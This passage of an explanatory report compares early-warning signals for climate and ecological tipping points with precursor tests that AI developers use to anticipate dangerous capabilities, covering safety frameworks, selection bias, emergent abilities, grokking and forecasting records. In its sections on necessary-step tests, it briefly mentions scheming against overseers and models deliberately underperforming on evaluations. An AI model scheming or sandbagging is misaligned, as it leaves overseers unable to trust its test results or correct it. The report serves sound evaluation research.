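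The reply also doesn't settle whether the signals work. Some of the evidence Boers and colleagues cite comes from ancient climate records, including those in the 2008 study by Dakos and colleagues. Researchers chose these records because they ended in a shift. Boers and colleagues also cite controlled experiments, such as the one on Peter Lake, which avoid this problem.

Boers and colleagues tested some of the other explanations. For all four systems, they estimated the recovery rate with a method that allows the random disturbances to become more strongly correlated over time, and still found a loss of stability. For the Amazon, they checked that the result didn't depend on merging data from different satellite sensors. These checks make a false alarm less likely, but they can't rule out a smooth transition. Boers and colleagues acknowledge that weaker stabilising feedbacks don't guarantee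 a second stable state.

The four systems also don't provide independent evidence, because the ocean and atmosphere connect them. In one of the paper's simulations, slowing down in one system spread to a second that had no tipping point and caused a false alarm there. Multiplying the four likelihood ratios would repeat the mistake of the prosecutor in *People v. Collins*, who multiplied the probabilities of characteristics that tended to occur together.

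The two sides disagree less than one exchange suggested. In *Warning for climate tipping without compromising credibility*, Rietkerk, Haasnoot and van Vuuren (2026) wrote that Boers and colleagues had made a mistaken claim about slowing down, but withdrew the criticism in a July correction. Boers and colleagues were writing about linear systems, in which the pull back towards the stable state is always proportional to the displacement from it. The article was about systems whose stable state shifts in proportion to outside conditions, where the pull can still weaken. Boers and colleagues agree that such systems can slow down and cause false alarms.

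### The cost of a false alarm and of a miss

Rietkerk and colleagues accept that people might prefer a false alarm to an unexpected catastrophe, and that even a low probability of tipping can justify a warning. They still want fewer false alarms, because failed predictions of imminent tipping could make it harder to persuade people to cut emissions. They think the damage from gradual warming is reason enough to cut emissions.

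A miss is usually worse than a false alarm, but false alarms can be far more common. In the simulated population, raising the likelihood test's detection rate from 61 to 90 percent also raises its false-positive rate from 5 to 55 percent. At a base rate of 10 percent, the more sensitive setting catches 29 more transitions per 1,000 systems and causes 450 more false alarms. That setting is worth using if a miss is more than about 16 times as bad as a false alarm. At a base rate of 1 percent, a miss would have to be about 170 times as bad.

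An alarm can also be correct but too late. Du Plessis and colleagues point out that people need time to decide, and that their action then needs time to take effect. An alarm 15 years before a transition is too late to prevent it if an effective response takes 20 years, unless the system can briefly pass its threshold and still recover. It may still leave enough time to prepare for the consequences. A government trying to prevent a collapse and a farmer planning for one may therefore need different horizons and alarm thresholds. Nobody needs to wait for a warning to take an action that is free and can only help.

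Even a good warning system can encourage people to take more risks. Diekert, Heyen and colleagues (2025), in *Do early warning signals of tipping points lead to better decisions?*, modelled a system that sends a warning when an indicator passes a trigger value. The University of Augsburg explains the model with a fishery, where the people who set the catch don't know how much fishing the stock can stand. A scientific agency monitors the fish, calculates the indicator and warns them if it passes the trigger, and they then adjust the catch. Diekert and colleagues found that the absence of a warning can lead to riskier behaviour, because it suggests that the tipping point is still some way off.

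Taking more risk when there is no warning can be reasonable if the absence of a warning makes a transition much less likely, which depends on the detection rate. With a base rate of 10 percent and 5 percent false positives, the absence of an alarm lowers the probability of an approaching transition to about 4 percent if the alarm detects 61 percent of them, but only to 8 percent if it detects 25 percent. A fishery manager who relied on a detection rate inflated by selection on the outcome would therefore underestimate the risk when no alarm occurred, and might increase the catch in a stock already close to collapse.

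## AI precursor tests chosen after a capability appeared

Like the fishery manager, AI companies want early warning. They want to know that a model is close to a dangerous skill, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, in time to prepare safeguards. Evaluators therefore use precursor tests, which measure an easier or earlier skill to warn of the dangerous one, called the target capability. For example, a test of whether a model can troubleshoot routine laboratory work might warn that it is close to being able to help make such a weapon.

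*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) sets out the usual reasoning behind precursor tests. As long as models fail the test, the developer assumes it can safely train larger ones. Once a model passes, the developer should still have time to add safeguards. This works only if the target capability is much harder than the precursor skill and the developer tests often enough to catch models that have the skill but not yet the capability.

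### How a test score leads to action

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit rules. Its automated tests measure proxies for a dangerous capability, and each has an "indicative threshold", a score the company sets in advance. If a model reaches that score, an internal committee can declare that it has the capability or order slower checks, such as laboratory studies. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, so the same scores also serve as advance warnings. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach, but in August the company announced that it would revise the framework.

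That same month, after testing an unreleased model called Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. Under the rules, it then paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). More than three weeks later, after further tests, OpenAI decided that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026).

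Google DeepMind bases its safety framework on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Version 2.0 of the framework called for "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold". Google DeepMind (2025) still described early-warning evaluations as the core of its risk assessment when it introduced version 3. The latest version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), adds Tracked Capability Levels in some domains.

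Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also ties safeguards to capability thresholds, but Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give detailed advance notice of which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed one. It relies instead on an overall argument about risk, which it publishes every three to six months. For automated AI research, the policy suggests that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds might be sensible, and these would amount to precursor tests.

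A company that fixes the pass mark before testing a model has less room to fit its standard to the results. Leaving the choice open lets a company use better tests as they appear, but it also lets the company decide which tests matter after seeing the scores. The companies differ only in degree, because OpenAI's committee also uses its own judgement about the evidence as a whole.

OpenAI wants its tests to have "high precision and high recall". Recall is the detection rate, and precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Evaluators can estimate recall from models that have the dangerous capability, but they also need models that lack it to estimate precision.

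### The missing controls

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, objects that earlier research on warning signs in AI training proposed indicators without measuring how often they raise an alarm in training runs where the capability never arrives. Howe does not mention ecology. The comparison with lakes and populations is this report's own and does not come from the company frameworks either.

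A model that gains the target capability is like a lake that tips, and a high precursor score is like rising variance. The controls are models that never gain the capability, and those with high scores are false alarms. Suppose that eight models can now write working attacks on software, and that all eight had earlier passed a test on explaining known security flaws, giving the test a detection rate of 100 percent. If two other models passed without gaining the ability to attack, then eight of the ten models that passed gained it, but if 40 others passed without gaining it, only eight of 48 did. A researcher who studies only the eight dangerous models cannot tell which is the case.

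Good controls are hard to find. A model that passed the precursor test but lacks the target capability might have gained it with a little more training, so the alarm may have been early rather than false. Howe calls such runs "budget-censored" and separates them from runs in which the capability could not have formed. Howe adds that for the largest models, a company has only one training run and no comparison run in which something blocked the capability. Carpenter and colleagues, by contrast, could use neighboring Paul Lake as a control.

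Evaluators also need to establish, without using the precursor score, that a model has the target capability. O'Brien and colleagues took this precaution by sorting their lakes before looking at any warning signals. If a company declares a capability present partly because a model did well on proxy tests, those tests will later seem to have predicted it. A retrospective study could avoid this circularity by relying on separate evidence, such as trials with human users.

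The ecologists' chance transitions have no close counterpart in AI. A model seldom gains a complex skill by chance, whereas a population can die out through a run of bad luck. A model can pass a single noisy test by luck, but repeating the test would usually reveal this.

### Forty benchmarks and nine steps

Dakos and colleagues chose systems that had tipped, but took their signal from a theory that existed before they looked at the records. AI evaluators can usually test every important model, but they may choose the signal after a capability has appeared, when they can search hundreds of old benchmarks for one that rose at the right moment.

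Suppose that a company has released ten models in sequence, and that a dangerous capability appeared at one of the nine steps between them. A researcher looks through 40 benchmarks that have nothing to do with the capability. Each jumps once, at a step chosen at random. On average 40/9, or about four, will jump at the step where the capability appeared. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (8/9)⁴⁰ = 0.99.

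A benchmark that jumps at the same step as the capability gives no advance notice, so the researcher might look for one that jumped a step earlier. Unless the capability appeared at the very first step, the chances of finding one are the same as for a jump at the same step. The researcher is almost certain to find several "precursors", and if the published account names only the best one, a reader cannot know that the other 39 benchmarks were checked.

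The remedy is to test the chosen benchmark again on another capability and another sequence of models. These are the results if all 40 benchmarks are still irrelevant and each sequence is independent:

| Sequences a benchmark must match | Expected number of benchmarks that match them all | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 99% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 5% |

The best of 40 benchmarks has to succeed three times before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. *Declare and Justify*, a 2024 paper on the assumptions behind AI evaluations, points out that a record of repeated success may be hard to build, because there may not be many generations of models before they become dangerous.

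Adding controls does not solve this problem by itself, because a researcher who tries enough benchmarks will find one that separates the dangerous models from the harmless ones by chance. That benchmark can be tested fairly only on models that were not used to choose it. Ecologists have the same problem on a smaller scale, with 336 possible analyses of the plankton data. An AI researcher can also make both mistakes by searching for an indicator and then checking it only on models that gained the capability.

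### Scores that rise together

On real benchmarks, most scores rise as developers use more data and computing power, starting with the easy benchmarks, so the jumps are not random. Scores on a school arithmetic test would have jumped before almost any later skill appeared, including hacking and designing proteins. Even if the jumps were random, about 31 of the 40 irrelevant benchmarks would have jumped before the dangerous capability if it appeared at the eighth of the nine steps.

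Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, is a common factor of this kind. In their experiments, models with the same loss performed about equally well on a range of tasks, even if they differed in size and amount of training data. The researchers could therefore infer a good deal about many skills from the loss alone.

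Both *Declare and Justify* and *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* warn that a third factor underlying both the precursor skill and the dangerous capability could make them appear together, leaving no time to respond. Such a factor can also give an irrelevant test a good predictive record for years.

Such a test is still somewhat useful while the pattern lasts. But if scale alone drives both scores, the amount of computing power already provides the same warning, much as a count of the animals made Kendall's tau redundant in the simulated population. The test will also fail when a developer reaches the target capability another way, such as by training a small model on specialised data. To find out whether a precursor adds information beyond scale, evaluators would have to compare models of the same scale that scored differently on it.

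### Emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues (2022) compiled the best-known list of sudden capabilities after those capabilities had appeared. Their paper, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, GPT-3's scores on simple arithmetic problems stayed close to zero until the model reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), then rose sharply. An appendix listed dozens of other tasks with the same pattern.

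Wei and colleagues chose these tasks because scores on them had jumped. This is a reasonable way to show that jumps occur, but it cannot show how often dangerous skills will arrive abruptly. Estimating that also requires the tasks that improved gradually, some of which their appendix lists separately.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer counts, the average score is p¹⁰. If the researcher counts wrong symbols instead, the average is 10(1 − p).

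| Probability of getting each symbol right | Perfect answers | Average number of wrong symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.7 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

The second column stays near zero and then rises sharply, while the third falls steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks, appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model ranked the correct choice first. They also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

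"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" raises the problem of many comparisons. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 possible scoring rules and results from about ten families of models. That makes about 88,000 combinations, so a few will show a sudden jump by chance.

Wei and colleagues noticed that the probability models gave to correct answers rose while their scores were still near zero, so a more lenient scoring rule might have given a warning. But someone who picks that rule after seeing the jump in scores is choosing the indicator in hindsight, and has not shown that it would warn of the next capability. The stricter rule may also measure danger better, because a cyberattack with one wrong step in ten usually fails.

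Later work suggests that scoring explains many but not all of the jumps. Du and colleagues found that on some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their training loss fell below a certain value, even under continuous scoring rules.

### Taking apart a network that had already learned

Grokking is a sudden improvement late in training, long after a network seems to have stopped learning anything useful. Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied it in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a small network to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours, and showed it 30 percent of all possible sums. It soon memorised these but failed on the rest for thousands of further passes through the data. Then it abruptly began to get the unseen sums right.

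To find out how, the researchers took the finished network apart. It had learned to turn each number into an angle. For a number a, it computed the sine and cosine of wa, where w is 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how fast the angle turns. It then combined two numbers with the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

and favoured the answer c for which cos(w(a + b − c)) is largest, which is the correct sum. The network used five values of k.

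Nanda and colleagues then tested copies of the network saved earlier in training. They measured how well each copy performed using only the parts of its calculation that relied on those five frequencies, and how badly it did on the memorised sums without those parts. Both measures changed gradually well before the abrupt improvement. The network had been building the method all along, and the improvement came when it discarded what it had memorised.

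This result is unlikely to be a coincidence, because Nanda and colleagues derived the two measures from how the network works rather than by searching through many benchmarks. But the measures could not have served as a warning. The researchers knew which five frequencies to keep only because training had finished, and a network with a different random start may settle on others. They acknowledged that they could not predict when the improvement would come.

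They also lacked a control, a network that built part of the method and never generalised. Howe later assembled 466 training runs that included some such networks. In networks that classify handwritten digits, a rule combining several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 training steps, about 60 percent of the delay before generalisation. But in networks that do clock arithmetic, no rule could give useful warnings while keeping false alarms at or below 5 percent. The networks that could not generalise showed stronger signs of progress than the successful ones showed before generalising.

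In the same project, one signal that could be computed without knowing the correct answers seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. When Howe tested it on new runs under rules fixed beforehand, it raised false alarms. Further analysis showed that it had mostly detected the changes Howe had made to the training, not the approach of generalisation.

### A precursor with a perfect record

Howe's experiments on language models come closer to the controls that ecologists wanted. They concern a simple skill called induction. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", a model with this skill predicts "Potter". The part of the network that does this, the induction head, relies on another part, the previous-token head, which records the word before each word. Howe used the previous-token head as the precursor.

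The precursor appeared before the skill in all seven series of publicly released models, which came from three families. That is a detection rate of 100 percent, but the false-positive rate cannot be calculated from these series because all of them had gained the skill.

Howe trained 45 small networks. Thirty had the same design and the same kind of data, and differed only in their random starting point. Ten were trained on text without repetition, which gave them nothing to practise induction on, and the other five had a single layer, which makes induction impossible. Among the first 30, the order in which the precursor formed matched the order in which the skill appeared almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.977. Scale cannot explain this, because all 30 were the same size. The median warning was 975 steps, about 15 percent of the training run.

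A rule based on the training loss ranked the networks equally well, but its median warning was only 50 steps, even though Howe chose the threshold in hindsight to make the rule perform as well as possible. A strong correlation therefore doesn't mean there is time to act.

The precursor raised no false alarms in the blocked networks either. Howe suspected that these controls were too easy. In their training text, keeping track of the previous word helped only when something repeated, so developing the precursor would not have improved the blocked networks' predictions. Howe designed a second artificial language in which the previous word helped with ordinary prediction, and trained ten more networks on it. The precursor appeared in all ten, although none of them could gain induction.

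The signal appeared in every model that gained the skill and in none of the first set of controls, but it also appeared in every control in the second set, a false-positive rate of 100 percent. Controls are informative only if they include systems that could show the signal for some other reason, as the healthy beehives did.

This also limits Howe's rule for predicting when induction will appear. Across 80 runs, the warning came about 84 percent of the way to the appearance of induction, so multiplying the time of the warning by 1.19 gives a forecast. The rule held in five new runs at an untried setting, but all the runs supporting it acquired induction. In the second language, the blocked networks, which could never acquire induction, developed only the precursor, after 650 to 4,400 steps. The rule would have predicted induction in them at about 770 to 5,200 steps. The dating method for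 the Atlantic circulation had the same weakness.

To repair the test, Howe raised an alarm only when the precursor and some early copying behaviour appeared at the same test point. This combined rule, set before the second experiment, raised no false alarms there and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps. Howe reports no false alarms from the appropriate rule in 33 blocked runs overall. If we treat these runs as a random sample, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The networks were tiny, and the experiments covered a single, well-understood skill. For most dangerous capabilities, nobody yet knows of a comparable precursor inside the network.

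### Necessary steps

Evaluators can avoid choosing a precursor in hindsight by deriving it from a threat model, a description of how someone could cause harm with an AI system. They ask which skills the harm requires and write tests for those skills before any model has the target capability. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) describes such precursors as components indispensable to the full capability. Its example is scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. A system cannot reason about undermining the people who oversee it unless it can first reason that other people can affect it. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) calls such precursors "but for" skills and proposes that standards bodies agree on a list.

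Choosing a skill because the target capability requires it is the best defence against the charge of selection. Nobody picked the skill for having risen at the right time, so the calculation with 40 benchmarks does not apply. If the skill truly is necessary, every model with the target capability must have it. The detection rate is then 100 percent by logic, so there is no need to estimate it from past cases, which may be biased.

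The same logic gives no protection against false alarms. Write N for the necessary skill and C for the target capability. Since P(N | C) is 1, Bayes' theorem reduces to

P(C | N) = P(C) / P(N).

If 10 percent of models have the target capability and 12 percent have a skill necessary for it, a model with the skill has an 83 percent chance of having the capability. If half of all models have the skill, the chance is 20 percent. If all of them have it, the chance is 10 percent, the same as without the test. The most obviously necessary skills tend to be the most basic. For example, a model must be able to read to plan a cyberattack, but every harmless chatbot can read too.

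The guarantee against misses is also limited to the model that the evaluators tested. A larger successor could gain both the necessary skill and the dangerous capability between two rounds of tests. Knowing that the skill is necessary does not show that it appears well before the capability, so a developer needs separate evidence of that gap to conclude that further scaling is safe.

A test can also miss a skill that a model has. The evaluators may not find the instructions or tools to bring it out, or the model may deliberately underperform, which OpenAI's framework lists as a possibility to prepare for. If a test detects the necessary skill in only 90 percent of the models that have it, it could miss a tenth of the dangerous ones.

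It may also be uncertain whether a step is necessary. *Declare and Justify* warns that if a supposed precursor turns out not to be a prerequisite, developers could build a dangerous model without seeing the warning. A threat model based on how people do a task may overlook a different route that an AI system could take. People can also supply missing steps themselves. OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release. A model that failed at four of them might still be dangerous if it solved the one stage that had stopped a particular group, because that group would not need the model for the other four.

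Experimenters can sometimes test directly whether a step is necessary for a capability by blocking it and seeing whether the capability still appears. Howe's single-layer networks, which never learned induction, are a simple case. The same test would be hard to run for weapons design, because it would require training a series of very large models, some of which would have to become dangerous.

A necessary-step test is most useful for deciding which models need closer study. Suppose it catches every dangerous model and also flags half of the harmless ones. If 10 percent of models are dangerous, the test clears 45 percent of all models and leaves 55 percent for slower and more expensive checks. Fewer than one in five of the flagged models are dangerous, so a company that treated every flag as proof of danger would usually be wrong.

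## AI precursor tests checked against later results

A precursor chosen in hindsight can look good by luck, so the best evidence comes from predictions that researchers published before they knew the result. Several such predictions about AI can now be checked. Most concern benchmark scores, and very few concern a dangerous capability itself.

### Predictions published in advance

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, asked whether ordinary benchmarks can predict scores on harder tasks. They collected scores for 77 language models on eight standard benchmarks covering skills such as general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The scores rose together so closely that three weighted sums of them captured about 97 percent of the variation between models, with the first alone capturing nearly 80 percent.

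They then fitted a curve from these three summary scores (S₁, S₂ and S₃) to accuracy on a harder task. In its simplest form it is

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z = b + w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃.

The constants b, w₁, w₂ and w₃ come only from the weaker models. Accuracy is 2 percent when z is −4, 12 percent at −2, 50 percent at 0 and 88 percent at 2. A sudden jump can therefore be the steep part of a smooth curve sampled at too few points. Even models that score only slightly above chance help locate the steep part.

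In May 2024 Ruan and colleagues published their fitted equations and promised to test them on later models. By September they had tested them on 20 new models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B, far larger than any model used to fit the equations. The equations predicted scores accurately on tasks from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities. Their predictions were "a bit off" for school mathematics problems with plain prompting, but still better than predictions from computing power.

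This result is good evidence that the curves do more than describe old models. The new models were also chosen by release date, not because they had gained a skill. But the result falls short of an advance warning, because stronger models had already made these jumps before May 2024 and people already knew the jumps would come. The equations also need a new model's benchmark scores as input, so they can predict what a finished model can do but not when such a model will arrive.

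Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, did forecast dates, in two steps. A straight line predicts the best model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers, from its release date. An S-shaped curve then predicts a benchmark score from the rating. In February 2025 they forecast the scores for January 2026 on three benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools:

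- SWE-bench Verified, 500 real bug reports from programming projects
- Cybench, 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions
- RE-Bench, seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that 1 matches a human expert.

The first two benchmarks have separate forecasts for a simple agent and for the best agents anyone had built. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of SWE-bench Verified with the study's simple agent and 62 percent with the best public one.

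The table below compares some of these forecasts with the results and with the median answers of 421 people who took a forecasting survey on the same benchmarks. The survey figures and most of the results come from the research group Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The simple-agent result comes from gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026), a blog post about the benchmark's February 2026 leaderboard.

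| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues | Median of 421 forecasters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, best agent | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, simple agent | 54% | not asked | 76.8% |
| Cybench, best agent | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 (on five of the seven problems) |

Pimpale and colleagues' method was too optimistic about the best programming agents and too pessimistic about the other three. They had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because most of their data predated models trained to reason at length before answering.

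They also forecast that the best agents would reach 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026. That was nearly right. Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists 93.9 percent for Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April. They expected simple agents to reach that score in January 2028, but Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) page shows one at 97 percent by September 2026, at least 16 months early. Scores this high need some caution because Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

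For RE-Bench, the forecast date for matching the human expert was December 2026, with a 95 percent interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The result fell inside the interval, but the interval spans almost eight years, so this is a weak test of the forecast.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, also included forecasts, which its makers graded in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They had predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 percent. Overall, they estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Forecasters thus tended to expect too much progress in programming and too little in hacking, so adjusting the pace of every forecast by the same factor would not have fixed both errors.

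### Why a backtest is weaker than a forecast

In a backtest, researchers fit a method to older models and then use it to predict the scores of newer ones, even though those scores are already available. Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods on 38 models this way. The method they went on to use had a typical (root-mean-square) error of 9.5 percentage points. The three percentage forecasts in the table missed by about 6, 23 and 16 points, a typical error of about 16.

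Three forecasts are too few to measure the difference precisely, and they were harder than the backtest because they reached almost a year ahead, while some backtest windows lasted only two months. But there are general reasons to expect a method to do worse when forecasting the real future than in a backtest.

One problem with testing a method on old data is that researchers can see how each version performs and keep the best. Ruan and colleagues, for example, used three summary scores partly because three gave the best predictions in most of their experiments. They checked that other choices gave similar results, which makes a lucky choice less likely, but only a test on models that nobody had seen when the method was chosen can rule one out.

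Old data also can't reflect later changes in how developers improve models. A method may succeed in predicting 2023's models from 2022's because developers were improving both in the same way. Reasoning models broke that pattern just as Pimpale and colleagues were making their forecasts.

Knowledge of the outcome can also leak into the method. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of AI systems that answer forecasting questions, gives this as one reason to distrust tests on questions about past events. Even when the method is a curve with a few constants, which can't store past outcomes, the researcher may know them when choosing the curve and the benchmarks.

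### Predicting a jump from models that still fail

Ruan and colleagues' curves work best when some models already score above chance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used models that had not yet made a jump to try to predict it. They gave weak models extra training on examples of the task (fine-tuning). Fine-tuned models begin to succeed at an earlier stage of general training than ordinary ones, and the more examples they get, the earlier they succeed.

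They measured the stage of training by the training loss. If E is the loss at which the skill first appears after fine-tuning on D examples, their equation is

E = k(log D)^a + C.

They estimated k, a and C from models fine-tuned on different numbers of examples, then reduced D to the few examples a user might include in a prompt. The resulting E is the predicted loss at which a model will gain the skill without fine-tuning.

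They used versions of a model with 3 billion parameters to predict when models with 7 and 13 billion would begin to succeed at four tasks. The table shows how much more computing power the first successful model needed than the strongest model used to make an accurate prediction. The last column gives the equivalent time if the computing power of large training runs doubles every nine months, a rate that Pimpale and colleagues cite. Better training methods would shorten these times.

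| Task | Computing power ahead | Approximate warning |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in many subjects | 4.3 times | 19 months |
| School mathematics problems | 3.9 times | 18 months |
| Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times | 11 months |
| Common-sense questions | 1.9 times | 8 months |

A warning of 8 to 19 months could be long enough to prepare safeguards. But Snell and colleagues chose these four tasks because larger public models had already shown jumps on them, so this backtest can't show how often the method would predict a jump that never comes. Their equations also assume that the skill will appear at some level of loss.

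Snell and colleagues made one prediction without knowing the answer, for a difficult programming benchmark called APPS. LLaMA 2 models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters, almost always failed on it. They predicted that the family would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because that would take a much larger LLaMA 2 model trained on the same kind of data.

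The method also lacks a control like Howe's blocked networks. Applying it to a dangerous capability would require fine-tuning a model on examples of the dangerous task, which could make the model better at that task.

### High scores without a clear effect

An AI system's test scores are easier to forecast than the danger it poses. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, the median forecaster gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for biological and similar weapons from medium to high during 2025, which it did. That doesn't show that 30 percent was a bad estimate, since events with that probability happen three times in ten. Raising the level was also OpenAI's own judgement, based partly on proxy tests, rather than a separate measurement of what people can do with the model.

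*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Both groups spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks that stand in for skills with dangerous uses. The researchers chose the models for their high scores on biology benchmarks and used them without the safety filters that block dangerous requests.

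Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, report that a leading model had outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on a written test of practical problem-solving. In their own study of novices working on biology problems at a computer, those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models were from the same generation, and several were also used in Hong and colleagues' trial.

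In the laboratory, 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6 percent, the trial is compatible with a rate with AI anywhere from 1.6 to 17 percent.

The trial therefore can't rule out that AI doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. Hong and colleagues calculated that they would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that large. By a standard calculation, a trial would need somewhat more than 300 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

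Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. The second figure was clearly too high. But the predicted ratio, 2.25, lies inside the trial's interval, so they may have judged AI's benefit correctly but underestimated how hard the tasks are.

Other results from the trial lean towards a modest benefit. People with AI tended to get further through each task. Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all the tasks after seeing how few people had finished, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62). That interval includes no effect, and an analysis designed after the main result is weaker evidence than one planned beforehand.

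The users may explain the gap between the two studies' results. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' study rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, so some laboratory skills may be easier to learn by watching.

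These models come closest to the healthy beehives that set off the alarm. Someone who had used the written tests to predict success in the laboratory would have expected a much larger effect than Hong and colleagues observed in their trial. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to one of the models in that trial, Claude Opus 4, partly because the company's own smaller trials had found that it gave notable help with acquiring biological weapons.

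The trial still doesn't prove a false alarm, because it can't exclude a substantial effect, and more skilled users might have gained more. Newer models might also help more, in which case the written scores gave an early warning instead of a false one. Estimating a false-positive rate would require many models that lack the capability, but this trial tested one generation of leading models as a group. Adding participants would only make the estimate for that group more precise.

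### A capability that rose faster than its tests

A precursor can also lead forecasters to expect too little. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited set of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking for general release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and drew a straight line through the best models since early 2025. Mythos Preview arrived about seven months earlier than that trend implied, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months.

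Several older benchmarks hid the jump because the best models were already close to the maximum score. On the S-shaped curve, an increase of 2 in z raises accuracy from 50 to 88 percent in the middle, but only from 95 to 99 percent near the top. Mythos Preview scored much like its competitor GPT-5.5 on these tests, but newer and harder benchmarks showed a large difference between them.

Some of those harder benchmarks came out only after Mythos Preview, so they could not have provided early warning of it. They also account for much of the jump in the index, so the seven-month figure depends partly on hindsight. Epoch AI lowered this risk by combining many benchmarks, including the older ones, instead of picking those with the largest jump. The Cybench forecasts support the same conclusion without hindsight. By the end of 2025, months before Mythos Preview, both Pimpale and colleagues and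 the median survey forecaster had underestimated progress on Cybench by 16 to 20 points.

The jump was also uneven. To attack a program, a hacker has to find a flaw in it and then write code that exploits the flaw. Epoch AI found a clear leap in exploiting flaws but not in finding them. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 organisations rose in May to more than three times its 2025 level, but the organisations were also spending far more on the search, and earlier models were already good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, which is heavily checked software.

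High scores at finding flaws gave little indication of when models would become good at exploiting them, even though finding flaws looks like an ideal precursor. An attacker who starts from nothing has to find a flaw first, and models were good at finding flaws before they became good at exploiting them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a similar contrast between continued improvement on separate hacking puzzles and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

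Whether Mythos Preview broke the trend depends on how one measures it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argues that it did not, given its larger size and the time that had passed. In that view, the surprise was that developers could again make models much larger. A forecast based on computing power might catch this change if the developer disclosed how much it used, but a forecast based on release dates would miss it.

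### A test that looks forward

None of these studies measures both error rates for a precursor of a dangerous capability. A study that did so would fix its rules before anyone knew the results:

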